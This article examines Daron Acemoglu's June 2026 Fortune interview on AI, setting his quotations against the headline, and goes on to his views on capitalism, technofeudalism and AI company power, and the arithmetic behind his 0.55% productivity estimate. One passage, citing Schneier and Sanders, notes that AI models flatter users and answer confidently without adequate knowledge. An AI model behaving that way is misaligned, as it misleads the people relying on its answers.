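# Daron Acemoglu's June 2026 Fortune interview on AI: his claims and the evidence for them

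## What Acemoglu said and what the headline added

On 21 June 2026 the American business magazine Fortune published an interview with Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about the likely effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on the economy and democracy. The article, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), was written by Nick Lichtenberg, the magazine's business editor. Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity only a little over the next ten years, dismissed most public talk about the technology, warned of unrest if a large share of graduates could not find work, and called for a debate about what AI should do for workers.

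The article combines direct quotations from Acemoglu with long stretches of Lichtenberg's paraphrase, along with a headline, subheadings and a one-line summary. The distinction matters because some of the most alarming wording is not Acemoglu's.

### Acemoglu's work before the interview

Acemoglu (born 1967 in Istanbul) took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 1992 and is an Institute Professor at MIT. In 2024 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Simon Johnson, also of MIT, and James Robinson of the University of Chicago. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured the three for studying how institutions form and make countries rich or poor (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024). The laureates distinguish inclusive institutions, meaning rules that spread power and opportunity, from extractive ones, which concentrate both in a few hands.

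Part of that work concerns revolution, so Acemoglu was discussing his own subject when he brought up revolutions in the interview. Rulers who face an uprising can promise economic reform, but people have little reason to trust them to keep the promise once the danger has passed. Sometimes rulers can end the threat only by handing over power.

His other line of research, much of it with the economist Pascual Restrepo, is about when new machines replace workers and when they create new work for them. He draws on both lines of research in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, the book he was about to publish when he spoke to Fortune. Dizikes (2026) summarizes the book's economic argument in *Retooling to help democracy revive*. American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5% a year for about three decades after the Second World War. Then computers took over many of the clerical and factory jobs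 that had paid a middle-class wage to people without a degree, and in recent decades incomes have grown by about 0.5% a year. Many of the workers left behind turned away from democratic institutions.

Acemoglu, in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, puts much of the blame on liberals themselves, and in particular on a college-educated elite that became politically dominant and cut itself off from everyone else. His alternative is "working-class liberalism", a politics of jobs, public services and shared prosperity that leaves communities room for their own values. This explains why an interview about AI spends so much of its time scolding the left. (He has critics of his own: The Economist went after his work in August 2026, as Alberto Garzón complained in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026).)

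### The interview, claim by claim

Lichtenberg opens with Acemoglu's estimates that AI will add a total of roughly 0.55% to total factor productivity (TFP) over the next decade, and that companies will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when the same inputs produce more. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can also rise because workers get more equipment.

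*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a guide to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods, describes growth in labour productivity as approximately the sum of TFP growth, the contribution from extra capital per hour of work, and the contribution from a more skilled or experienced workforce. If firms give their workers 10% more equipment per hour, and capital earns 40% of income, output per hour rises by about 4%. TFP does not change, because the firms are no better at turning inputs into output. Acemoglu's 0.55% is a forecast of TFP growth, not of growth in labour productivity.

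Acemoglu uses "task" to mean a unit of work, such as drafting a letter, that a person or a machine could do, and he treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation moves a task from people to machines or software. He told the economist Tyler Cowen on 15 July that he was "100 percent not" against automation, which has spared people a great deal of back-breaking work since the Industrial Revolution (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). He worries about a period in which companies automate quickly and create little new work for the people they displace.

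Lichtenberg next quotes Acemoglu's first use of "brainless," which was about capitalism: "I find all of this discussion of capitalism so brainless." Acemoglu said people should be talking about the growth of corporate power and about how AI displaces workers and widens inequality. Asked how much of the AI discourse was also brainless, he answered, "About 80%." In Lichtenberg's paraphrase, he then explained that he meant thinking that is speculative or close to fictional, not stupid as such.

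The headline phrase, "the 'brainless' AI discourse", is therefore a fair enough combination of a question and an answer, though it leaves out the explanation. The explanation does not entirely excuse him, because a little later, discussing "technofeudalism" (the idea that capitalism is turning into a kind of feudal rule by technology companies) and AI that automates every job, he says, "People are saying such stupid things. I can't believe it." The 80% figure expresses exasperation. He did not count anything, and nobody could check the figure.

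Some of his exasperation is with his own side. He told Cowen that he sees himself within the left-liberal tradition, and he told Fortune that much of the left is "a big contributor" to the problem and that he was sick of the phrase "colonizing AI". He objects to the word capitalism because it lumps together countries as different as Sweden, Egypt and Honduras. In the headline, this became "the myth of capitalism". One subheading puts the sentence "Capitalism is a completely useless word" in quotation marks, but his words in the article are milder: "I don't like the term capitalism." He prefers to ask whether a country's institutions are inclusive or extractive. According to Lichtenberg, he places the AI "hyperscalers", the few companies that dominate large-scale AI and computing, firmly among the extractive.

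Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is small, but he does not rule out large gains. "It's not that you cannot get big productivity gains from automation," he said, only that it is harder than people presume. A machine has to do a task much better or much more cheaply than a person does. If the saving is slight, or is cancelled out by the cost of fitting the system into a business, companies can automate a great deal and gain little. He sees a better route in AI that lets workers do things they could not do before, which he calls new tasks. He gives podcasts as an example of a new product that expanded the demand for news. He also agreed when Lichtenberg cited Acemoglu's own finding that most research on AI and productivity looks at easy, well-defined tasks, which make up too little of the economy to generalise from.

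Acemoglu said that for really large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring it with the cognitive tests that people take. The DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares these and other definitions and criticizes them all, partly on the ground that human intelligence is not very general.

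Acemoglu does not define AGI in the interview, so people can disagree about what counts as "close". The view that AGI is still some way off and the example that current models cannot read a room appear only in Lichtenberg's words.

Acemoglu suggested that democracy and social peace would be at risk if "30%, 40% of new university graduates can't find jobs": "Wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions." Fortune called this "the Gen Z revolution risk" in its headline, using the common name for people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. Acemoglu spoke of graduates and "youth", and he presented the unemployment figure as a hypothetical.

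An AI that profitably automates 5% of tasks, as Acemoglu forecasts, would hardly put a third of graduates out of work unless nearly all the job losses fell on beginners. He seems to recognize this, since Lichtenberg paraphrases him as saying that big companies should, paradoxically, hope he is right about AI's limited usefulness. He thinks a revolution might follow if his forecast turned out to be wrong. But he immediately added that revolutions are unpredictable and that young people in the past did not have Instagram or TikTok, saying, "Perhaps that changes things. I have no idea."

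Lichtenberg adds that Acemoglu saw a possible early sign of trouble in that spring's graduation ceremonies. NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) reports that students at the University of Central Florida booed a real estate executive, Gloria Caulfield, for calling AI "the next industrial revolution", and that a week later students at the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 81% of Gen Z respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Booing a speaker is far short of revolution, and the poll measures what young people expect, not jobs they have lost.

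The remedies Acemoglu offers at the end of the interview are thin. He wants Americans to discuss what is socially desirable from AI, including "meaningful, dignified lives for workers", and not only what is technically possible or profitable. He also wants international rules for AI and cooperation with China, which he thinks is ahead of the United States in using AI in manufacturing, robotics and commerce, but behind in large language models. He admits that the politics are hopeless for now: "The only bipartisan issue in the United States right now is China bashing." He says people are "so blindly taken in" by what OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others offer because "we haven't articulated a reasonable alternative", but he does not describe one in the interview.

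The most sweeping sentence is in the article's summary line, where Fortune told readers that most of what they read about AI is wrong and that the stakes for getting it right are "existential". Neither claim appears in the text of Lichtenberg's article. The first goes further than Acemoglu did, since speculation may still turn out to be true. In arguments about AI, "existential" often refers to human extinction, which does not come up in the interview. The dangers Acemoglu describes are lost jobs, inequality and damage to democracy.

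The same conversation could support a much drier summary. MIT News highlighted the 0.55% estimate and the remark that big gains are not as easy as people presume. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), a notice from an MIT research centre, describes the subject as "what is missing in the current AI discourse". Fortune had presented him in a similarly dramatic way in February. Angelo's *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’* (2026) reported his views on American democracy under a headline that had him warning it "won't survive" unless two things changed.

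### The two camps he rejects

Acemoglu rejects the view that AI is mostly a fraud, though someone who saw only the June headline might think he holds it. He made this plain when he spoke to the same reporter again two months later. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, published on 15 August, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he rejected two camps. One is so sure AI will be good for everybody that any challenge "drives them insane". The other, which he places on part of the left, denies that AI has any real abilities and calls the models "stochastic parrots", programs that string likely words together without understanding them.

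Acemoglu said you need to have your "head in the sand" to believe the parrot story now. He said the leading models had made real advances in comprehension, coding and science, and said of mathematics, "it's really great, the way proofs are being done". But he did not accept "some inchoate belief that everything will work out fine".

This account of the technology is more favorable than the one in June, and he has kept to it since. In October he posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects them with replies by Gans, an economist. In the posts, Acemoglu wrote that "current AI models have impressive capabilities" and asked whether the laboratories were building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

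His doubts about productivity have more to do with AI being uneven than with it being bad at everything. In August he borrowed the phrase "jagged frontier" from Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school to describe a technology that is exceptional at some tasks and unreliable at others, and said using it takes "a lot of detailed babysitting". He saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Employment in customer service, an obvious target for chatbots, had barely changed.

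Acemoglu also named an opponent he respects, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. They disagree mainly about the size of AI's productivity gains, which Brynjolfsson expects to be much larger than Acemoglu does. Both think developers should steer AI towards complementing people, and Acemoglu calls Brynjolfsson "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI".

In August he repeated his warning about joblessness in broader terms and with larger numbers. He said he did not think liberal democracy could survive if "50, 60, 70% of the people" lost their jobs and their dignity at work. This warning was also hypothetical, but he said unconditionally, "We need to redirect AI".

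That demand makes sense only if the rest of his account is roughly right, and an interview cannot settle whether it is. It is unclear whether the AI companies are extractive in the sense he and Robinson use, where the 0.55% figure comes from, and whether it still looks reasonable after the advances he praised in August. Large gains may require something close to AGI, or a very uneven AI might be enough if companies learn to work around its gaps. It is also unclear whether AI will create new tasks fast enough to hold up wages, and whether young graduates are already losing work to it. His claim about history is the boldest because "wherever" allows no exceptions, so a single country that had mass graduate unemployment and no revolution would refute it. If AI does need redirecting, it also matters whether anyone is able to do it.

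## Capitalism, institutions and the power of AI companies

Acemoglu told Fortune that the countries people call capitalist share nothing in how they organize their economies except that they have markets, "but so did the Soviet Union". *Capitalism*, his short chapter in the book *Economic Ideas You Should Forget*, had already urged academics to drop the word (Acemoglu, 2017). Some people use it for a system of exploitation and others for an ideal of efficiency. Some dictionaries define it by private ownership of businesses and equipment, others by free markets.

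Acemoglu is more concerned that the word "capitalism" draws attention to private ownership than that people define it inconsistently. Egypt under Hosni Mubarak and social democratic Sweden both allowed private ownership of capital, so both were capitalist by the most common definition. Knowing that people can legally own factories helps very little in predicting whether a country will get richer or who will share in the gains.

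### The quarrel with Marx and Piketty

Acemoglu and Robinson made this argument at greater length in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2015). They wrote that Uzbekistan and Switzerland both have private capital, but Uzbekistan has more in common with North Korea, which rejects capitalism. They were mainly arguing against the idea that capitalism obeys general laws that lead every economy with private capital to the same outcome.

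Karl Marx predicted that wages would stagnate, or at least that workers would get a shrinking share of national income. He also predicted that the rate of profit would fall as capital accumulated, and that industry would end up in fewer and fewer hands. But British wages had probably been rising for about two decades when he was writing. Workers' share of national income was under half in 1870 and reached two-thirds in the twentieth century. The rate of profit peaked at about 25% around 1870, slipped to about 20%, and then stayed there until the First World War.

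The prediction about concentration matters most for AI, and for a while it looked right. By the end of the 1890s, companies such as Standard Oil, Du Pont and Eastman Kodak dominated American industry, and several of them held more than 70% of their markets. Then popular anger changed the politics. Congress had passed the Sherman Anti-Trust Act in 1890, governments used it against the big trusts in the following decades, and the break-up of Standard Oil was complete by 1911. Concentration stopped rising and began to fall. In Mexico, by contrast, inequality kept growing under the authoritarian Porfirio Díaz until revolution broke out in 1910.

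The economist Thomas Piketty has a more modern law. Let r be the rate of return on capital, K the stock of capital, Y national income, s the share of income that people save, and g the growth rate of the economy. By definition, capital's share of national income is r × K/Y. In the long run K/Y settles at s/g, because saving builds up the capital stock while growth raises income. Capital's share is therefore r × s/g. If capital earns 5%, people save 12% of income and the economy grows by 3% a year, the capital stock equals four years of national income and its owners receive 20% of that income each year. If growth halves, their share doubles to 40%, provided that r and s stay the same.

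Acemoglu and Robinson doubted that they would, since slower growth can change both how much people save and what capital earns. They also examined data for 27 countries, some of it going back to the 1870s, and found that a wider gap between r and g, which Piketty treats as the main force behind inequality, did not go with a larger income share for the richest 1%. When they measured r by the interest on government bonds, a wider gap went with a smaller share for the top 1%. When they used estimates of what capital earns across the whole economy, the results were unstable and never statistically significant. They called the evidence tentative and did not claim to have found a cause.

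They also compare Sweden with South Africa. In both countries the richest 1%'s share of income fell for most of the twentieth century and began rising again around the 1980s. In Sweden the fall coincided with strong unions and high taxes. In South Africa it happened while white governments reserved 93% of the land for the "white economy" and kept black workers out of nearly all skilled jobs. Between 1911 and 1970 the average white South African's income went from about 11 times the average black South African's to about 14 times, so the top 1% share alone gives a misleading picture of inequality under apartheid.

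### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Acemoglu and Robinson prefer to classify countries by whether their institutions are inclusive or extractive. Extractive institutions favour the powerful at everyone else's expense, which leaves most people little reason to invent or invest. In *Political Institutions and Comparative Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) write that countries with secure and inclusive property rights and the rule of law get richer, while countries without them stagnate or decline.

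A country's politics determines which kind it gets. Political institutions give some people formal power, such as the right to vote or make laws, while wealth and organization give some groups informal power. Whoever has power shapes the economic rules, which influence the technologies people develop, the skills they learn and the prices they pay. These in turn affect growth and inequality, and the resulting distribution of wealth affects later politics. The worry about AI is that a company grows rich under today's rules and spends the money on getting rules that favor it more. Acemoglu and Robinson do not think this is inevitable. Chance and political struggle can break the cycle, as they did in the United States after 1900.

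The 2015 paper is good evidence against general laws of capitalism, but weaker evidence against using the word "capitalism", because a category can be useful even if no law covers everything in it. Conversable Economist's *Many Capitalisms* (2025) quotes a writer named Gras, who compared "capitalism" to "rheumatism" and "indigestion" and concluded that it "must be abandoned or differentiated". Acemoglu wants to abandon the word, while a large body of research in political economy differentiates between kinds of capitalism.

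The best-known example is *Varieties of Capitalism*, a 2001 book edited by the political scientist Peter Hall and the economist David Soskice. They distinguish liberal market economies such as the United States, where companies deal with workers and investors mainly through competitive markets, from coordinated ones such as Germany and Sweden, where companies rely more on lasting arrangements with unions, banks and each other. This distinction separates Sweden from the United States, which answers much of Acemoglu's complaint. It doesn't answer all of it, because he also asked about Egypt and Honduras, and Hall and Soskice were comparing rich democracies.

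Cruder schemes sort economies by who owns capital and whether markets or planners direct it. Exploring Economics' *Capitalism* (2024) reports an objection that fits Acemoglu's views: these categories do not help explain Scandinavia, Soviet Russia or Yugoslavia, and power relations between classes, the state and civil society matter more.

Acemoglu's own categories also group dissimilar countries together. In the 2017 chapter he put Mexico's market economy closer to communist North Korea than to Switzerland, which seems at least as odd as putting Sweden beside Honduras. Jon Hartley, interviewing him for the Hoover Institution (*Daron Acemoglu, MIT Economics Prof, Institutions, Economic Growth and AI*), suggested that "liberal" and "illiberal" might be better labels. Acemoglu has a good case that institutions explain more than ownership does. But "completely useless", the phrase in Fortune's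 subheading, is too strong for the word "capitalism", which he and Robinson used throughout a paper.

### Technofeudalism

In the Fortune interview, Acemoglu called talk of technofeudalism stupid but gave no argument against it. Its best-known advocate, the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, bases his case on the difference between profit and rent. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he said in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024). Rent in this sense is income from controlling something that other people need access to, while profit comes from making something and selling it in a market.

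In *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, Varoufakis (2026) explains the mechanism with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. By using the assistant for small jobs, a customer trains it to know their tastes. Its advice is good, so the customer comes to trust it. It then suggests an electric bicycle and offers to order one. Amazon did not make the bicycle, but it keeps up to 40% of the price. Varoufakis calls this cut "cloud rent". He calls the machines that make it possible "cloud capital", and says they produce changes in people's behaviour. He does not regard Amazon's site as a market, since buyers and sellers meet there only when the company's algorithm matches them. He compares the site to Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry.

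He also rejects two weaker versions of the idea. He says nobody is going back to the Middle Ages, because technology companies invest on a scale that no feudal lord did. He also doesn't think data is the new land. If a law giving people full property rights over their data could end the new system, then that system was never very different from the old one.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI subscriptions, which Varoufakis considers ordinary capitalist business. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek undercut that business with a free service that he rates as good as ChatGPT. Varoufakis (2026) concludes in *Can we escape AI slavery?* that technology companies will turn instead to AI assistants with such detailed knowledge of their users that leaving one would feel like a divorce. He expects cloud rents to drain spending power from the rest of the economy until profits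 and rents both collapse.

The forecast about subscriptions has not held up so far. He wrote in February that companies selling AI as a commodity would have to switch to collecting rents or fail, and by July Cowen was describing Anthropic's revenue growth as "through the ceiling". The companies could still fail, since growing revenue doesn't guarantee a profit, but customers clearly did not all leave for the free service.

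Some of Varoufakis's sharpest critics are on the left. Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, calls the popularity of feudal language a sign of "intellectual weakness". He sees little difficulty in treating Google as a regular capitalist firm if its business is producing search results, which takes enormous investment. Varoufakis answers that a search result is not a commodity, because Google does not sell it to the person who searches. The French economist Cédric Durand has his own version of the techno-feudal thesis. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), he defends it against Morozov and against Frédéric Lordon, who fears that talk of a new feudalism distracts people from breaking with capitalism itself.

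Varoufakis concedes that whether to call this a break with capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation". He also admits that economists struggle to separate rents from profits in the data, which makes his central claim, that rents are overtaking profits, very hard to check. But whatever the system is called, a company that stands between buyers and sellers and is hard to leave can charge both. Acemoglu says something quite similar when he calls the AI giants extractive, so he shares much of the diagnosis despite his contempt for the word technofeudalism.

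### Data colonialism

The phrase that Acemoglu is sick of, "colonizing AI", sounds like a garbled version of "data colonialism", a term from *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018). Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego told the LSE Review of Books that they use the term for a social order now taking shape, in which elites are once again grabbing the world's wealth for themselves. The resource being taken is now data about human life, rather than the land, raw materials and labour taken under the old colonialism. According to a review in Lawfare, they mean this literally, as a new era of colonial rule with stages of exploration, exploitation, expansion and extermination.

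The best part of Couldry and Mejias's case in *Today’s colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* (2024) is about the hidden work in poorer countries that goes into training AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others have documented this work, which the industry rarely acknowledges. Couldry and Mejias insist on the word colonialism because they see more here than an improvement in capitalist technique. The gains go to a few, and the work comes from some of the same parts of the world that European empires exploited.

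The analogy is weaker for ordinary users. Couldry and Mejias compare clicking "accept" on unread terms and conditions to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out to people who did not understand it. The historian Quinn Slobodian disputes this comparison in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, he writes, whereas most users never see the harvesting of their data. Users also get real pleasure from their phones, and more than half of Americans have money in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, which makes them unlike most conquered people.

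Slobodian accepts that the word "empire" may help to mobilize people against polluting data centres or algorithmic discrimination, even if it explains little. He suggests that the rival "digital empires" of the United States, China and the European Union are varieties of digital capitalism that differ in how far the state directs investment and regulates. This is a much better argument against the colonial vocabulary than any in the Fortune interview, and Slobodian keeps the word "capitalism", which Acemoglu wants to drop.

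### The profit motive

Acemoglu has a harder time answering the argument that companies simply build the AI that is profitable. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives the example of a doctor with an AI assistant. The assistant could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

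They find the same incentives in the design of the models. Developers have worked hard to make AI better at using the web and email, but the major models still flatter people and answer confidently without the necessary knowledge, both of which users like. The technology also doesn't require a company to keep training new models at the largest possible scale, or to run one on every web search.

Jodi Dean makes a more openly Marxist version of this argument in her post *AI is Capital*. Billions of people produced the writing and conversation that AI companies use as training data, and a few companies own the result. Dean regards local campaigns against data centres as class struggle, because they slow the building of computing capacity and so raise the cost of replacing workers.

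Schneier and Sanders use examples from China and Switzerland to show that different incentives produce different kinds of AI. Chinese developers give away smaller and cheaper models, which the Chinese government hopes will spread its influence. In Switzerland, universities and other public institutions built a model called Apertus on publicly owned computers powered by hydropower. They trained it entirely on data licensed for the purpose.

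These comparisons support the claim about incentives, but they also support Acemoglu's position. Switzerland, which he and Robinson contrast with Uzbekistan, has private ownership of capital. It could produce Apertus without abolishing capitalism, but it needed public bodies with money, computers and a reason to build it. A capitalist country can produce either Apertus or ChatGPT, and who pays the developers is a much better predictor of which it will be. Acemoglu also objects to letting profit alone decide what companies build, so he and Schneier differ here mainly in vocabulary.

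### Are the AI companies extractive?

Lichtenberg, paraphrasing Acemoglu, gives three reasons for calling the AI giants extractive: their ownership is concentrated, they have captured their regulators, and they make their money by harvesting people's data and attention. This stretches the theory, which is about a country's rules, not companies. In that theory, extractive institutions hold back technological progress, but the AI companies have made plenty of it, and Acemoglu praised their advances in August. "Extractive" can fit them only in a looser sense, as companies that use their power to take from others and to keep the rules in their favour.

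"Concentrated ownership" could mean that a few companies control the industry or that a few people control the companies, and there is decent evidence for both. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* says the number of companies behind the American data-centre boom "could easily be counted on the fingers of one hand". It also cites an estimate by S&P Global economists that spending on data centres and related equipment made up 80% of the growth in US private demand in the first half of 2025. Varoufakis points out that start-ups that want to build serious AI have to rent computing power from these few companies.

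AI investment is also concentrated by country. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites Stanford University figures showing $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, more than twenty-three times China's. The US amount was about 83% of the world total of $344.7 billion. But investment is a poor measure of market share, because a country can attract most of the money and still have a dozen companies competing for customers. Figures for private investment may also understate what China spends through the state.

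Slobodian points out that tens of millions of Americans own part of Big Tech through their pensions, which weakens the charge against the people behind the companies. But owning shares this way gives them little control. Some founders hold special shares with extra votes, which he says make it difficult for other shareholders to change how a company behaves.

Regulatory capture means that an industry has so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. People's Democracy (2026), a weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), claims this has already happened. It reports that more than 450 organizations now lobby on AI in the United States, up from 6 in 2016, and that Meta set up a political fund in 2025 with tens of millions of dollars to fight state AI laws. It also says that 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business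 groups and 16% were with civil society.

These numbers come from a party newspaper, which is not a neutral source, so they would need checking against official registers. Even if they are correct, they measure only lobbying effort. Organizations that want stricter rules lobby too, so a count of 450 might be evidence of a fight over the rules rather than regulatory capture. Stronger evidence of capture would be a particular rule that officials wrote to benefit the companies and that harmed the public.

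It is unclear whether technology companies have captured the state or the reverse. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), a debate between Durand and Morozov, sets out two readings of the technology billionaires' closeness to Donald Trump: either they use political influence to shape regulation and collect rents, or the Republican Party has tamed them and they pay tribute. Slobodian notes that governments have become steadily better at blocking digital services and forcing companies to comply. The companies have considerable political power, but this evidence is not enough to show that they have captured the state.

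The charge about data and attention applies to some companies much more than others. Google and Meta built their businesses on selling advertisers access to their users. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less need to hold users' attention, and Varoufakis, a critic of the industry, calls AI subscriptions an ordinary commodity. Yet Acemoglu grouped OpenAI and Anthropic with "a few other hyperscalers", as if they all had the same business model.

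The stronger complaint against the AI laboratories is about training data, because they needed an enormous amount of other people's work to build their models. Schneier and Sanders list taking publishers' content and revenue among the problems that market incentives cause, and the Swiss model is evidence that developers can train on licensed data. In Capitalisn't's *Is Technological Progress Good for Everyone?*, Acemoglu discusses how badly managed property rights over data can deepen inequality and exploitation. Varoufakis differs from him in thinking that better data rights would not reduce the platforms' power.

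If AI companies had strong market power over their customers, their prices should be high, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek gave its service away, and Chinese developers keep releasing affordable models. Dean, however, writes that computing power is scarce and getting more expensive, so some businesses now find that AI costs more than human workers. A shortage can raise prices even in a fiercely competitive industry, so expensive computing power does not prove that any company has a monopoly.

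### Cowen's objection

Cowen put the best case against worrying about concentration to Acemoglu in July, on Conversations with Tyler. Many large American companies already use open-weight models, often Chinese ones. The developers of these models publish the numbers that the models learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Some people claim that such models trail the best private ones by only nine months. Cowen thought the figure was debatable but still concluded that the market is "extraordinarily competitive" and almost cannot stop being so, because no company can charge much for a model when last year's version is nearly free. He expected the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

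Acemoglu said he goes back and forth on whether the makers of the big models will end up with the profits. He put the chance that they will not at "30 percent or so", but added that he was "just making it up". It is getting easier to distil a model, meaning to train a cheaper one on the answers of an expensive one, so rivals can catch up. The profits would then go to companies that supply the model makers, such as the chip designer Nvidia, or to companies that build applications on top of the models.

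Cowen asked why the figure was not 95%. Acemoglu replied that if nobody could dominate the market, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little to compete over, as would the United States and China. The companies' valuations and the sums they invest suggest to him that investors expect a winner to take most of the gains.

This argument is weak. Investors may well be betting that one company will win, but they have been wrong about such bets before. Companies also compete hard in industries that no company ever dominates.

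Cowen is persuasive about the models but much less so about the hardware. Acemoglu's own 30% scenario offers a better reply to him, though Acemoglu did not press it. If the profits move from OpenAI to Nvidia, they still go to a very large company, and Cowen's users are no better off. Open models weaken a company's control over the model, but they do not help much with this problem, because anyone running a big model still needs chips and data centres, and a few companies control most of those.

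Acemoglu also worries about centralization that would not show up in prices. Developers of large language models gather all the data they can into one system that is meant to do everything. He thinks a free society needs its knowledge and decisions more spread out, an idea he connects with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Cowen replied that drawing on all available knowledge is mostly good, and that centralized knowledge need not mean centralized power. Acemoglu granted that his worry might be excessive, but he would still prefer more specialized models, trained on high-quality data for particular fields. He said China has more of them than the United States.

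## How the 0.55% productivity estimate is calculated

The 0.55% in the June interview comes from Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which lists some of other people's forecasts for AI, which were many times larger. Goldman Sachs predicted a 7% rise in world GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points a year of US productivity growth for a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute thought AI and other automation could add as much as 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. The economists Korinek and Suh had a baseline in which GDP doubles in ten years.

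Acemoglu calculates the estimate by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. He calls the results "back-of-the-envelope numbers" and says several times that some of his assumptions are speculative. People quote the figure without these caveats.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that a small efficiency gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that gain times the part's share of output. For AI, Acemoglu's version is:

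TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose handling invoices makes up 2% of all costs in the economy, and new software makes it 10% cheaper. Total costs fall by 0.2%. The economy can produce the same goods with 0.2% fewer inputs, or about 0.2% more goods with the same inputs, so TFP rises by 0.2%. This calculation doesn't require tracing how invoices help produce other goods, because in a reasonably competitive economy, what people pay for an activity reflects how much it contributes to everything else.

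The theorem is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions behind a large forecast explicit. For AI to raise TFP by 10%, it would have to produce something like a 20% saving on half of all the work in the economy.

### The three inputs

Acemoglu's first input is the share of work exposed to AI, meaning work that AI could perform or speed up substantially. He calculates it from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who assessed, with help from GPT-4, how much of each task's activities AI can carry out. Acemoglu adds up these ratings by occupation and weights each occupation by its share of total US wages, which gives an exposed share of 19.9% of labour tasks.

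He acknowledges that this figure does not distinguish tasks that AI will take over from tasks where it will help a person, and that it includes no dates or costs. The ratings do allow for some future improvements, such as new software built on language models.

The second input is the share of exposed tasks where the benefits of using AI exceed the costs. Acemoglu takes an estimate of 23% from Svanberg and colleagues. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives 4.6% of tasks.

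The last input is the saving on each task. Acemoglu averages the results of two experiments, one by Noy and Zhang on professional writing tasks and one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on call centre workers, and gets a 27% saving in labour costs. But labour is only part of the cost of a task, because firms also pay for equipment and buildings. After adjusting for labour's share of costs in each industry, he arrives at an overall saving of 14.4%. The full calculation is then:

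0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu puts the annual equivalent at about 0.064%. If TFP would otherwise have grown by 1% a year, AI would raise that to about 1.06%, too small a change to notice in the official statistics.

The 23% is the weakest input. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, but Acemoglu applies their result to every kind of AI. A factory that uses computer vision to inspect parts has to install cameras and software, while an employee can start using a chatbot subscription the same afternoon. Language models also have costs, such as checking the output and reorganizing work around it, but there is little reason to think the 23% would be the same for them.

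The 27% savings figure measures how much an AI assistant helped people in the two experiments, but a company that hands a task over to AI completely can save nearly all the labour cost. Acemoglu also tried more generous assumptions. His total rises to around 0.9% if he adds an experiment by Peng and colleagues on programmers, who gained more than the writers and call centre workers did, or if he allows for cheaper computer chips.

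### Hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu then lowers his estimate. He argues that the experiments covered "easy-to-learn" tasks and that AI will do less well on "hard-to-learn" ones. A task is hard to learn, in his sense, when the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success. AI has to learn such tasks mostly by copying people, so it has no obvious way to become much better than they are.

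The words "easy" and "hard" are a little misleading, because they describe how a machine learns a task, not how difficult people find it. Proving a theorem is very hard for most people, but a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can learn from its attempts. Deciding which of two employees to promote takes no exceptional ability, but it is hard for a model to learn because nobody may ever know whether the choice was right. This distinction helps explain how Acemoglu could praise AI's mathematics in August 2026 and still expect its economic effects to be modest.

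He estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy, and he assumes that AI saves about a quarter as much on the remaining 27%:

0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53%

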